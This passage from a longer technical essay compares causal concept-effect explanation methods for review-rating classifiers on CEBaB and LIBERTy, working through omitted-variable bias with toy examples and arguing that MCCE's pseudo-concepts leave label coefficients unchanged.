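Generated edits clearly outperform the other methods. Averaging over ten texts helps every method, as expected, because the ICaCE is itself an average over possible wordings. With matching, adding more texts eventually makes the results worse, because later matches resemble the original less and less.

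Matching is limited by which reviews are in the candidate pool. When Gat and colleagues added the true human edits to the pool, the learned encoder's overall error dropped from 0.52 to 0.09. The encoder nearly always selects the right text when it is available, but the original pool lacks it because no other diner has written it.

This comparison did not include CPMs, so one can only compare figures across the two papers. The figures are roughly on the same scale, since matching on labels with one text has an L2 error of 0.81 for BERT in both. However, a random review has a better cosine distance than label matching in Wu and colleagues' results (0.53 against 0.60) and a worse one here (0.62 against 0.58), so small differences between the papers mean little.

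CPMs trained on sampled pairs should learn roughly the average of N's output over reviews with the right labels. Label matching with ten texts computes such an average directly, without a proxy. For RoBERTa, label matching has errors of 0.66 on L2, 0.48 on cosine distance and 0.41 on the difference of norms, while the input version of the CPM has errors of 0.66, 0.46 and 0.42. For BERT, the proxies are a little better, with L2 errors of 0.63 and 0.60 against 0.68 for label matching. So most of what a CPM gains from sampled pairs seems to be available by averaging N's outputs over ten matching reviews.

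T5, trained on the same collection of human edits as the CPMs, scores 0.42 for BERT with a single text, while both CPMs score 0.45 (lower is better). ChatGPT scores 0.47 without any examples, so a CPM needs thousands of human edits to do slightly better than a general-purpose language model from 2023 did with none.

Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark, about the positions that texts take on topics such as abortion and climate change, and found similar patterns. GPT-4 wrote its reference counterfactuals, which probably favours methods that also use a language model to write counterfactuals.

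### Later comparisons

Toker and colleagues repeated this comparison on LIBERTy in 2026, and matching beat the generated edits. The edits did worst on the disease data, where their order-faithfulness was 0.36, below the 0.5 expected from guessing the signs. Newer language models may write better edits, but those edits would still depend on a guess about how changing one concept alters the others.

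CPMs would face the same difficulty and others. LIBERTy supplies 500 texts for training an explanation method and deliberately omits counterfactuals, on the grounds that real users don't have any. A CPM would have to rely on sampled pairs, which must match on every concept except one. Seven other concepts with just two values each have 128 combinations, so there would be about four texts per combination even if the texts were spread evenly. These pairs also hold the other concepts fixed, whereas LIBERTy's interventions let them change.

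*Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates each concept's effect on a language model directly, from the model's answers to an original question and edited versions of it. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the edits only remove concepts, while on BBQ, which tests for social bias, they also replace one value with another. A Bayesian statistical model then combines the answers. It assigns each concept to a broader category and estimates how far effects in each category tend to be from zero. Each effect estimate comes with a 90% credible interval, so a user can see when the answers leave an effect uncertain, whereas a CPM returns only a single estimate.

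### What each approach costs

| | Causal proxy model | Generated edit | Matched review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | pairs of texts, N's output on them, and training | a prompt, or a small model trained on human edits | a pool of reviews, with labels or a trained encoder |
| Work for each estimate | P and N each process the review; the hidden-state version also needs a source review | a language model writes a text; N processes it and the original | a search; N processes the match and the original |
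| Explaining another classifier | train a new proxy | reuse the same edits | reuse the same matches |
| What the user can inspect | the estimate, and word scores in the hidden-state version | the edited text | the matching text |

The last row matters because it affects whether a user can catch errors. If a generated edit removes the diner's disappointment along with the bad service, the user can see this and discard the edit. A CPM trained on edits with the same fault returns only numbers, so the user can't tell from its output that part of the "effect of service" comes from removing the disappointment.

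Proxies are still useful when speed or privacy matters most. A company that wants to estimate concept effects for millions of reviews, or that can't let its texts leave its own servers, may prefer running a small network to calling an outside language model. Running T5 locally also keeps the texts private, but it is slower because T5 generates each edit word by word. The company could train the proxy on generated edits instead of human ones, much as Wu and colleagues proposed, and spot-check it by generating new edits for a few reviews and running N on them.

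## Why unobserved concepts distort the estimates

CEBaB labels four concepts, but diners also write about prices, waiting times and portion sizes. A classifier N that predicts star ratings can respond to all of these, so an explanation built from the four labels may attribute an effect of price to the food. The size of this error depends on how the explanation method learns, and one kind of training data can avoid it altogether.

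### What the completeness assumption says

Wu and colleagues assume that the labelled concepts completely mediate the effect of U, the state of the world, on the text X. In symbols,

X = f(C₁, …, Cₖ, V),

where C₁ to Cₖ are the labelled concepts and V is the writing factor. Two evenings with the same food, service, ambiance and noise would then lead to the same review, provided V is also the same.

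On its own, this equation is easy to satisfy, because V can include anything missing from the list. Wu and colleagues describe U as the part of the world that gives rise to the concepts, so if price is not one of the concepts, it belongs to V and the equation holds by definition. The assumption therefore rules something out only when combined with a second condition, that V is independent of the concepts. If expensive restaurants tend to have better food, a V that includes price varies with food quality, and the second condition fails.

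Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) state this condition openly in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. To explain image classifiers, they divide the content of an image into labelled concepts and everything else. The list of labelled concepts can be incomplete as long as those concepts are independent of the rest. They tried the framework on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as "smiling" or "wearing glasses". For each classifier they kept a subset of the labels and treated the others as part of the rest. Attributes of the same faces are unlikely to divide into two independent groups, so the condition is probably false in their own example.

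Goyal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that one usually cannot hope to account for every confounder between a concept and an image, so they preferred to change the images directly.

### Unlabelled but readable

In most of statistics, a hidden cause is something nobody recorded. Suppose researchers compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, but have no record of how ill each patient was at the start. The initial severity affects recovery directly, and the data may contain no information about it.

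The text is the only input to a text classifier N, so a diner's bad mood can't change N's output unless it shows in the wording. Facts that the text doesn't mention can still make concepts vary together, as when good management improves both the food and the service, but they can affect N's output only by changing the text.

An unobserved concept affects N's output but has no label in the data, though a reader could usually find it in the text. For example, a review might call the meal overpriced when the dataset has no column for price. The problem is therefore easier than the medical one, since somebody could add the label or a model could learn to detect the concept.

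Holding the text constant while comparing good food with bad does not remove the distortion, because a fixed text also fixes what the diner says about the food. Goyal and colleagues point out that the concepts shape the text, so one cannot simply condition on it. A remedy has to separate the information about price from the information about food. MCCE, a method from 2024, attempts this with learned variables.

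### When a missing label matters

An unobserved concept distorts the estimated effect of food only if N responds to it. It must also either vary with food in the data or change how strongly N responds to food.

We can illustrate each case by removing the service labels from the toy classifier example, where score = 2 × food + 1 × service. Both concepts are +1 when good and −1 when bad, and each is good in half of the reviews. The estimate below is the average score of reviews with good food minus the average score of reviews with bad food. A linear regression on the food label would give the same estimate.

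| Classifier | Reviews in which food and service agree | Estimated effect of food | True effect if service is good | True effect if service is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × food | 75% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 × food + service | 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 × food + service | 75% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 × food + service + food × service | 50% | 4 | 6 | 2 |

In the first row, N's output does not depend on service, so the missing label does not distort the estimate. In the second, N's output depends on service, but service is good equally often in reviews with good and bad food, so its influence cancels out. The third row is the standard case of confounding, and the estimate is too high by 1 for every review.

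The last row has no confounding. The food affects this classifier's output more when the service is good, and 4 is the correct average effect. But that estimate is off by 2 for every review, and the ICaCE-Error measures error on individual reviews.

This last problem is probably common, because classifiers return probabilities. As in the S-Learner's logistic regression, the curve that converts the sum into a probability makes the effect of one concept depend on the others, even if the sum contains no interaction. Almost any unobserved concept that N responds to will therefore change individual effects to some extent.

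Sometimes an unobserved concept varies with food because the food causes it. If careful cooking makes diners wait longer and they write about the wait, the wait is a consequence of the better food. Its influence on N is part of the effect of changing the food itself, but not of the effect of editing only the words about food. An example from Bjøru and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. They considered photographs of young women without makeup whom a classifier had rated as unattractive. The estimated probability that makeup would reverse the rating was 0.41 if the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows changed along with it, and 0.35 if that shape stayed fixed. The researchers could compute both answers because the nose and eyebrows had labels. Without the labels, a user might not know which answer a method had estimated.

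### Omitted-variable bias

For a linear explainer, the error has an exact formula. Let L be the labelled concept and M the missing one, both scaled to average zero, and suppose that N computes

N = a × L + b × M.

M can be written as a part that follows L plus a remainder r that is uncorrelated with L:

M = d × L + r, where d = covariance of L and M ÷ variance of L.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

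N = (a + b × d) × L + b × r.

Since r is uncorrelated with L, a regression of N on L alone gives the coefficient a + b × d instead of a. The difference, b × d, is the omitted-variable bias: N's weight on the missing concept multiplied by how much that concept changes, on average, when the labelled one increases by one unit. If there are several labelled concepts, each has its own d, which comes from a regression of M on all of them.

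In the toy example, food and service agree in 75% of the reviews and disagree in 25%, so their correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Both variables have a variance of 1, so d is also 0.5. The coefficient of food becomes 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 instead of 2. Food increases by two units when it changes from −1 to +1, so the predicted effect is 5, while the true effect is 4.

Counting gives the same numbers. Among reviews with good food, 75% also have good service and score 3, and 25% have bad service and score 1, for an average of 2.5. Reviews with bad food average −2.5 by the same reasoning.

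More reviews will not reduce this error, because the regression estimate approaches 2.5 as the data grow. A good fit does not rule out the error either. If food and service are uncorrelated, food alone explains 80% of the variance in N's scores, and the predicted effect is the correct 4. With a correlation of 0.5, food explains 89% and the prediction is 5. With 0.9, it explains 98% and the prediction is 5.8. The fit improves as the estimate gets worse, because food better predicts the missing service label.

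The bias can also make an effect look too small. Suppose N computes 2 × food − 1 × expensive, and good food goes with high prices in 75% of reviews. The coefficient of food is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the predicted effect is 3 instead of 4. Expensive and cheap restaurants have the same average score, because the better food offsets the higher price. Price is therefore uncorrelated with the score, and choosing concepts by that correlation alone would leave it out. Bjøru and colleagues chose their concepts in a similar way, by correlation with the attribute the classifier was supposed to predict, which can miss a concept like price.

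Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, raise the problem for concept explanations and also start from a linear model. They argue that the part of N's output due to unobserved concepts leaves a residual that prevents unbiased estimates for the observed ones. They do not derive the size of the bias or state that it arises only if d differs from zero. A residual unrelated to food makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

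The formula applies approximately to the S-Learner, which depends most directly on completeness because the labels are its only information about a review.

### What a proxy learns from sampled pairs

A causal proxy model takes the whole review as input, including any text about unlabelled concepts, so it can potentially account for service even without a service label. Whether it does depends on the pairs used to train it.

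Sampled pairs combine reviews by different diners that match on every labelled concept except one. If food is the only label, a review with bad food can be paired with any review with good food. In 75% of cases the partner has good service and N gives it a score of 3, and in 25% it has bad service and N gives it a score of 1. Nothing in the first review helps predict which kind of partner it will get. Under a loss that rewards matching the average, P therefore does best by returning 2.5 for every review with bad food, whatever that review says about the waiter.

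The correct score after the change is 3 if the service was good and 1 if it was bad. Because a CPM subtracts N's output on the original review, its errors differ from the regression's:

| Method | Score after the change, good service | Score after the change, bad service | Estimated effect, good service | Estimated effect, bad service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Regression on the food label | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
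| CPM, sampled pairs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| CPM, ideal human edits | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With sampled pairs, the estimate is 0.5 too low for reviews with good service and 1.5 too high for the rest. Three quarters of the reviews with bad food also have bad service, so the average estimate is 5, the same as the regression's.

The null-effect pairs, in which both texts are identical, have the opposite effect on P, because they train it to keep everything about a review. Some of this training might carry over to real changes, so that P responds to the service after all. But the pairs that represent real changes don't train P to do this, so any such benefit would be accidental.

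Labelling service too would remove the error, because the partner would then have to match on service. A matching method that compares whole texts, such as the learned encoder of Gat and colleagues, could also reduce the error by favouring partners that match on unlabelled content, if the pool contains any.

### What a proxy learns from human edits

An ideal editor who improves the food in a review leaves the description of the service unchanged. N's score then rises from −3 to 1 if the waiter was rude, and from −1 to 3 if the waiter was friendly. P's input is the original review, which shows whether the waiter was rude, so P can learn to predict 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. It needs no service label because the editor holds service constant.

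Edits work even when food and service always agree in the original reviews. A regression on those reviews cannot separate the two concepts, but the edited texts supply the missing combinations of good food with bad service and bad food with good service.

Gao and Chen write that the CPM approach assumes all the concepts involved are observed. This is correct for sampled pairs but too broad for human edits, because a CPM trained on ideal edits needs labels only for the concepts whose effects it must predict. It can still make errors on unlabelled content if it was trained on too few examples, but unlike omitted-variable bias, that error shrinks with more data.

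Both kinds of pairs follow one rule. For an additive classifier like the toy one,

average learned effect = true effect + b × average change in the unobserved concept within a pair,

where b is again N's weight on the unobserved concept. In the sampled pairs, service averages −0.5 in the reviews with bad food and +0.5 in their partners. The average change is 1, so the learned effect is 4 + 1 = 5. In ideal edits, the average change is 0.

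Real edits fall in between. Suppose editors who improve the food also turn bad service into good service in 10% of the pairs. Each slip changes service by 2 units, so the average change is 0.2 and the learned effect is 4.2. Editors would have to make this slip in half of the pairs to produce as much bias as the sampled pairs do. Only slips that regularly accompany a change in the labelled concept cause bias, because slips in random directions cancel out on average.

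### How clean the real edits are

CEBaB's labels can't show whether an edit also changed what a review says about prices or waiting times, so one has to read the edits. Some printed edits leave such unlabelled content essentially unchanged, including those in all six human-written pairs that Wu and colleagues gave to GPT-3 as examples of improved service. In one pair, a diner finds the dishes and the wine list "a bit pricey" and the staff inattentive, and the edit keeps the complaint about prices. In two others, the diners mention that the tables are close together, and the edits keep this too.

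The eight randomly chosen pairs that Abraham and colleagues print are less reassuring. In one, the afternoon goes from hated to loved, and in another, the HOTEL restaurant becomes a loud one. A third pair also changes something without a label. The text with negative food says "Food was disgusting and very unreasonable", and the version without an opinion on food drops the whole sentence. "Unreasonable" probably refers to the price, so the edit seems to remove a complaint about price along with the one about food.

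In two of these three pairs, the intended change removes a criticism and the accidental change also makes the review more favourable. Changes of this kind would bias the estimates instead of cancelling out. They may occur more often when the editor has to hide an opinion, because deleting a sentence is easier than rewriting it. But 14 pairs are far too few to estimate a rate, and Wu and colleagues may have picked their six because they illustrate the task well.

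Every text in CEBaB has labels for all four concepts, so one could get a better estimate by counting how often an edit aimed at food also changed the label for service, ambiance or noise, and in which direction. If editors rarely disturb the other labelled concepts, they probably don't disturb unlabelled ones often either. The comparison would be imperfect because editors may take more care with concepts they know the project is about.

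Learned editors can introduce the same bias. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator trained on street photographs may add cars when used to add bicycles, because the two appear together in its training data. Bjøru and colleagues describe a similar risk for faces, where a generator trained with only the label "young" may learn to add grey hair whenever it makes somebody old. If grey hair has its own label, training discourages the generator from confusing it with age, which they checked by looking at the generated images. Labelling the second concept does help here because the generator, unlike a human editor, has to learn what each concept looks like from labelled photographs.

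### How a slice could carry unlabelled information

The hidden-state version of the CPM may have a further problem, even with perfect edits. The argument in this subsection is an inference from that version's design, and Wu and colleagues did not test it.

To estimate the effect of good service, this version overwrites the service slice of P's internal state with the service slice from a review that describes good service. If P also stores price information in that slice, the swap replaces that too. For example, if the original review describes rude service and high prices and the other describes good service and moderate prices, the swap would change both, and the estimated effect of service would include some of the effect of price.

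Training on clean edits discourages this because the target output still reflects the high prices. P can reduce its loss by moving the price information elsewhere, such as to other token positions in BERT.

With GPT-2, everything that affects P's rating must pass through one of the four slices. Suppose P's classification head is linear, so the slices' contributions add up, and a complaint about price lowers the five-star score by 1 point. The four contributions must then add up to −1 for P to reproduce this effect on an unmodified review. If the service slice contributes −0.4, replacing it with the service slice of a review that doesn't complain about price removes those −0.4 points, and the estimated effect of service on the five-star score is 0.4 too high. P could shift this contribution to the food slice, but then the estimate for food would be wrong. However P divides the effect, the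 errors for the four concepts add up to 1 point.

A nonlinear head could avoid this constraint. P could store a copy of the price information in every slice, and the head could use the three copies that remain after a swap.

The published scores show no sign of a large leak. With human edits, both versions of the CPM have an L2 error of 0.41 for GPT-2, even though the input version has no slices to swap. But this comparison could miss a smaller leak, because independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. A leak that added an error of 0.1 would only raise the total from 0.41 to about 0.42.

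A direct test would take a source review with good service, create a second version that adds only "the prices were too high", and swap the service slice from each version into the same base review. If P's output differs between the two swaps, the service slice carries information about price. A second test would add the complaint to the base review instead. The complaint should lower P's rating after the swap about as much as it lowers N's rating when the base review is rewritten to describe good service. If it lowers P's rating by less, the swap has erased part of the complaint.

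Both tests could use existing texts from CEBaB. Researchers could withhold the noise labels and train a proxy with slices for only the other three concepts. CEBaB's noise edits would then replace the added complaint about price. Wu and colleagues found that the service slice also responds to the word "delicious", which suggests that the slices are not perfectly separate. But "delicious" concerns a labelled concept, for which P has its own slice.

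### How much CEBaB can reveal

If CEBaB's edits are clean, they are enough to detect omitted-variable bias in the estimates for the four labelled concepts. A method that attributes the effect of price to food will predict too large a change, which will raise its ICaCE-Error. But a missing label and a badly trained proxy can produce the same error, so the score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

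If human edits accidentally change concepts other than the intended one, a biased proxy can score well on the benchmark, because a CPM trained on human edits can learn the same accidental changes that the test pairs contain. For example, if editors often remove complaints about price when they make the description of the food more positive, the proxy gets a good score for an estimate of food's effect that is too high.

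CEBaB also can't show how strongly N responds to price itself, since none of its edits target price. An explanation could be accurate for all four labelled concepts and still omit the main reason for a low rating.

One way around this is to hide a concept that does have labels. Gao and Chen hid one of the four concepts at a time, then two, and measured the error for the remaining ones. For BERT, the L2 error of the S-Learner rose from 1.10 with one hidden concept to 1.29 with two. The error of the input version of the CPM, trained on human edits, went from 0.98 to 1.01, which is within the reported standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. (These errors are about twice those that Wu and colleagues report for the same kind of proxy, so the two sets of figures should not be compared directly.)

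The small change for the CPM fits the argument that edits make the missing labels unnecessary. The increase for the S-Learner is harder to interpret because Gao and Chen changed how it computes an effect. Their version subtracts N's output on the original review instead of the regression's own prediction, so it is penalised whenever the regression mispredicts the overall rating. In the toy example with uncorrelated food and service, the regression gets the correct coefficient for food and predicts a score of 2 after the food improves. The actual score is 3 or 1, so this version is wrong by 1 on every review even though there is no omitted-variable bias.

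CEBaB's training data may also produce less bias than ordinary reviews would. Even the smaller training set, with one text from each group, can include edited texts, and each edit changes one concept without regard to the others, which weakens the natural correlation between concepts. If food and service agree in 75% of the original toy reviews and editors flip one of the two in half of the texts, overall agreement falls to 50% and the correlation to zero. Hiding the service label then no longer biases the estimate for food.

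A stricter test would train the explanation methods only on unedited reviews, hide one concept, and use the edits only for scoring. LIBERTy, a benchmark whose texts come from an artificial process, is also suitable. Its training texts keep the correlations that the process creates, and its designers know the value of every concept, including any they hide.

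## Adding pseudo-concepts to stand in for unobserved ones

Human edits largely avoid the problem of missing labels, but few organisations have edited versions of their own texts. In November 2024, Gao and Chen posted a method that tries to work without such edits, called the Missingness-aware Concept-based Causal Explainer (MCCE). It looks in the text for the information that the missing labels would have supplied, turns it into extra variables called pseudo-concepts, and adds these to a regression on the labels. Gao and Chen present MCCE as the first framework designed to estimate concept effects when some concepts are unobserved.

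### How MCCE works

MCCE needs a set of reviews with labels for some of the concepts, and N's output on each review. It then has four steps:

1. An encoder turns each review into a short list of numbers, H. Gao and Chen assume that H contains all the necessary information about every concept, labelled or not.
2. A linear regression predicts each number in H from the labels, and MCCE subtracts the prediction. The remainders are the pseudo-concepts, Z.
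3. A linear model learns to predict N's output from the labels and the pseudo-concepts together.
4. To estimate an effect, the user changes one label, takes the model's new prediction and subtracts N's output on the original review.

If L is the table of labels, with one row per review, the second and third steps are

Z = H − L(LᵀL)⁻¹LᵀH

N(X) ≈ Lβ + Zγ,

where β and γ are the coefficients that give the smallest squared error. The term after the minus sign is the best linear prediction of H from the labels. Because Z is what this prediction misses, it is orthogonal to the labels (LᵀZ = 0), which for variables that average zero means uncorrelated.

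For example, the toy classifier computes 2 × food + 1 × service. Only food has a label, and food and service agree in 75% of the reviews. Suppose the encoder returns the exact value of service, +1 or −1. The best linear prediction of service from food is 0.5 × food, so the pseudo-concept is service − 0.5 × food.

| Food | Service | Share of reviews | Pseudo-concept | N's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
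| good | good | 37.5% | 0.5 | 3 |
| good | bad | 12.5% | −1.5 | 1 |
| bad | good | 12.5% | 1.5 | −1 |
| bad | bad | 37.5% | −0.5 | −3 |

The linear model then fits all four rows perfectly with the formula 2.5 × food + 1 × pseudo-concept. A regression on food alone would get all these reviews' scores at least slightly wrong.

### The case for it

Gao and Chen start with a classifier that is linear in its concepts, which they consider a reasonable approximation because concepts tend to influence the outcome proportionally. In such a classifier, changing a concept from c to c′ changes the output by (c′ − c) times the concept's true coefficient. The error of a linear explanation is therefore proportional to the error in its coefficients, so a good explanation requires unbiased coefficients.

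When all the concepts are labelled, ordinary least squares can estimate their effects. If some are unlabelled, the part of N's output that depends on them is left as a residue, and Gao and Chen attribute the bias to this residue. The pseudo-concepts are meant to absorb it. Making them orthogonal to the labels prevents collinearity, the overlap between variables that makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects, and ensures that they add only information the labels lack.

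The method also has practical advantages over a causal proxy model (CPM). It needs only ordinary labelled texts, not counterfactual pairs, and fitting a linear model takes little computation compared with training a second neural network. The coefficients also describe N's behaviour in general, whereas a CPM has to process one review at a time.

Gao and Chen list the coefficients of every remaining label for BERT with the food labels withheld, for each star rating relative to one star. Changing a label from negative to positive raises the five-star coefficient by 2.59 for service, 2.31 for ambiance and 1.78 for noise. Abraham and colleagues measured the average effects of these changes on their own fine-tuned BERT as 1.42 stars for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. The order is the same in both, though the units and the exact classifiers differ.

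Gao and Chen also trained MCCE to predict the human star ratings directly. For BERT, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 with one concept withheld and 0.71 with two, compared with 0.72 for the classifier. For Llama 3, a much larger language model, the scores were 0.75 and 0.74, compared with 0.78. They interpret the small drop from one to two withheld concepts as evidence that the pseudo-concepts capture critical information missing from the concept labels.

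Pseudo-concepts capture information about unobserved concepts. In the toy example, the pseudo-concept contains enough information about service to make the fit perfect. But the coefficient of food is still 2.5 instead of 2, the same as in the regression without a pseudo-concept.

### Why the label coefficients stay the same

This result holds beyond the example. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard result in econometrics, a least-squares regression on two groups of variables, L and Z, gives L the same coefficients as a regression on only the part of L that Z cannot predict. If Z is orthogonal to L, that part is all of L, so adding Z leaves the coefficients of L unchanged.

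For MCCE the proof takes two lines. The least-squares coefficients satisfy

LᵀLβ + LᵀZγ = LᵀN.

Gao and Chen prove that LᵀZ = 0, so the second term disappears and β = (LᵀL)⁻¹LᵀN, the formula for a regression on the labels alone. The two sets of coefficients are identical in every dataset, so the pseudo-concepts don't reduce their random error either.

The formula for omitted-variable bias shows what went wrong:

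N = (a + b × d) × L + b × r.

The bias, b × d, comes from the part of the missing concept that is correlated with the labelled one. The pseudo-concept is the remainder, r. Adding it gives the term b × r its own variable but doesn't remove the bias, because r is uncorrelated with the labels and never biased their coefficients. When service is the missing concept and food is labelled, the bias comes from the part of service that is correlated with food, and MCCE removes that part in its second step.

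Orthogonality prevents collinearity, as Gao and Chen intended. But the difficulty comes from the overlap between food and service, and removing that overlap from service credits all of it to food. A regression on food and the raw value of service would have to account for the overlap, and in the toy example it would find the correct weights, 2 and 1.

Penalizing large coefficients in the regression would not fix the argument if the penalty treats β and γ separately. Because LᵀZ = 0, the squared error splits into a part that depends only on β and a part that depends only on γ, so adding the pseudo-concepts still leaves the label coefficients unchanged.

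The other is logistic regression, for which the theorem does not hold exactly. Gao and Chen write their model with squared error, but judging by the published coefficients, N's outputs seem not to have been probabilities. If they were, a change in service could raise the probability of five stars minus the probability of one star by at most 2, but the coefficients imply an increase of 2.59. The outputs may be on the log-odds scale, which logistic regression uses. If the toy formula gives the log-odds of a good rating, these equal 2.5 × food + 1 × pseudo-concept, because service equals 0.5 × food plus the pseudo-concept. A logistic regression on these two variables would then also give food a coefficient of 2.5.

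If Gao and Chen fitted the printed coefficients by least squares, as their equation states, the theorem implies that a regression without pseudo-concepts would have produced the same label coefficients, and so the same ranking of service, ambiance and noise.

### Whether the pseudo-concept changes with the label

The theorem determines the coefficients, but MCCE's estimate also depends on whether the pseudo-concept keeps its original value or is recomputed when the user changes a label. The pseudo-concept is service − 0.5 × food, so recomputing it with a new food label changes its value.

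N gives a score of −3 to a review with bad food and bad service. The pseudo-concept is −0.5. If it stays fixed while food becomes good, the model predicts 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the estimated effect is 2 − (−3) = 5. If MCCE recomputes the pseudo-concept, its value becomes −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The model then predicts 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, and the estimated effect is 1 − (−3) = 4, which is correct.

Recomputing works here only because the encoder returned service and nothing else. Suppose it returned N's own score instead. The best linear prediction of the score from food is 2.5 × food, and the remainder is again service − 0.5 × food. The pseudo-concept therefore has the same value for every review as before, the coefficients are unchanged, and the fit is still perfect. But after the change to food, the recomputed pseudo-concept is −3 − 2.5 = −5.5, the model predicts 2.5 − 5.5 = −3, and the estimated effect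 is 0.

More generally, an encoder might return service plus some multiple k of food. With recomputing, the estimate is 4 − 2k.

| What the encoder returns | Estimate, pseudo-concept held fixed | Estimate, pseudo-concept recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| service | 5 | 4 |
| service + food | 5 | 2 |
| service + 2 × food (N's score) | 5 | 0 |

Recomputing the pseudo-concept is algebraically equivalent to regressing on the labels and the raw encoding. This regression compares reviews that have different food labels but the same encoding. If the encoding already reflects what the diner wrote about the food, this comparison holds most of the food's effect constant. Goyal and colleagues' warning against conditioning on the text applies here too.

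All three encoders give the same pseudo-concept, coefficients and fit, so a user could not tell from the data which row of the table applies. The user could tell only with an edited review, and MCCE is meant for people who don't have edited reviews.

Gao and Chen's equations, read literally, support recomputing the pseudo-concepts. Their formula for a single review uses the label vector twice, once multiplied by its coefficients and once in calculating the pseudo-concepts. To estimate an effect, they change a value in that vector and leave the text unchanged, so both terms change.

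But the same formula is a poor guide to what Gao and Chen did, because it builds the linear prediction from the labels of one review instead of from the whole table. Three labelled concepts with three values each give nine label columns, and the formula then works only with exactly nine pseudo-concepts. They report that nine or twelve worked best in this case. For twelve, they must have computed the pseudo-concepts another way, presumably by reusing the regression from the training data.

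Elsewhere, they derive the error of an explanation from the label coefficients alone and present those coefficients as the effect of each concept. Both steps make sense only if the pseudo-concepts stay fixed when a label changes.

The experiment also suggests that the pseudo-concepts were held fixed rather than recomputed. Gao and Chen used the final internal state of the fine-tuned language models as encodings, and these were apparently the same classifiers that MCCE had to explain. N computes its rating from this state, so the state resembles N's score far more than a clean record of the unlabelled concepts. Recomputing the pseudo-concepts would therefore push MCCE's estimates towards zero, and for estimates of zero the L2 distance and the difference of norms are equal. For BERT with two concepts withheld, these are 1.02 and 0.66, so the estimates were not close to zero.

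This evidence is indirect. BERT's final state has 768 numbers, and Gao and Chen don't explain how they reduced it to nine or twelve, so the reduction may have discarded information that N's rating depends on. Whichever calculation they used, there is no general reason to expect the correct effect of 4. If the pseudo-concepts are held fixed, the omitted-variable bias remains in full, and if they are recomputed, the estimated effect depends on how much the encoding reflects the labelled concept.

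Using the final state also means that this version of MCCE doesn't treat N as a black box. Someone who can only query N would need a separate encoder, which Gao and Chen did not test.

### Where the improvement comes from

MCCE nevertheless had lower errors than the S-Learner in all of Gao and Chen's comparisons. They describe the S-Learner as MCCE without the pseudo-concepts, and conclude from its higher errors that pseudo-concepts effectively mitigate the bias. If the label coefficients are the same, the improvement must come from something else.

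It comes from the last step, the subtraction. With the pseudo-concepts held fixed, the estimate is the sum of two terms:

estimate = (effect according to the label coefficients) + (the model's prediction for the original review − N(x)).

The second term is the model's misfit on the original review. The original S-Learner of Abraham and colleagues doesn't have this term because it subtracts its own prediction, but Gao and Chen's version does because it subtracts N(x). The misfit is substantial for a regression on only two or three labels. Adding pseudo-concepts reduces it and leaves the first term unchanged.

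In the toy example, one intervention changes the food to good in every review with bad food. Three quarters of these reviews also have bad service.

| Method | Estimate, bad service | Estimate, good service | Average estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| S-Learner, subtracting N(x) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| S-Learner, subtracting its own prediction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
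| MCCE, pseudo-concept held fixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

The mean absolute error falls from 1.25 to 1.00 when MCCE replaces Gao and Chen's version of the S-Learner, but the average estimate is still 5. The original S-Learner gets the same result as MCCE without an encoder.

MCCE can appear to correct omitted-variable bias even when there is none. If food and service are uncorrelated, this bias is absent, yet MCCE still reduces the error of Gao and Chen's S-Learner from 1 to 0 on every review.

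The better fit has some value because, as with a CPM, the L2 error depends only on how well the method predicts N's output on the edited review. Pseudo-concepts help with this prediction because they reflect the rest of the text. If a review complains bitterly about prices, they can indicate that N's rating will stay low even after an edit makes the waiter friendly. Pseudo-concepts therefore make MCCE better at predicting N's ratings, but not at dividing those ratings among concepts that occur together.

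The macro-F1 scores have the same limitation. The labels and the pseudo-concepts together span the same information as the labels and the raw encoding. A linear model with access to the classifier's final state should predict ratings about as well as the classifier, regardless of how the model distributes weight among its inputs.

### The experiment on CEBaB

Gao and Chen fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3 to predict star ratings on CEBaB. They withheld the labels of one concept at a time (four combinations), then two at a time (six combinations). They compared MCCE with their version of the S-Learner, with label matching, and with the input version of the CPM, trained on human edits. The scores are averages over the combinations, and lower is better.

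| Classifier | Distance | S-Learner, one withheld | CPM, one withheld | MCCE, one withheld | S-Learner, two withheld | CPM, two withheld | MCCE, two withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | L2 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| BERT | Cosine | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| BERT | Difference of norms | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa | L2 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
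| RoBERTa | Cosine | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | Difference of norms | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 | L2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 | Cosine | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | Difference of norms | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

MCCE beats the S-Learner in all 18 combinations of row and condition. It beats the CPM in nine, loses in eight and ties in one. Gao and Chen claim that MCCE performs on par with the CPM or better throughout, which is fair if "on par" allows for differences of up to 0.04.

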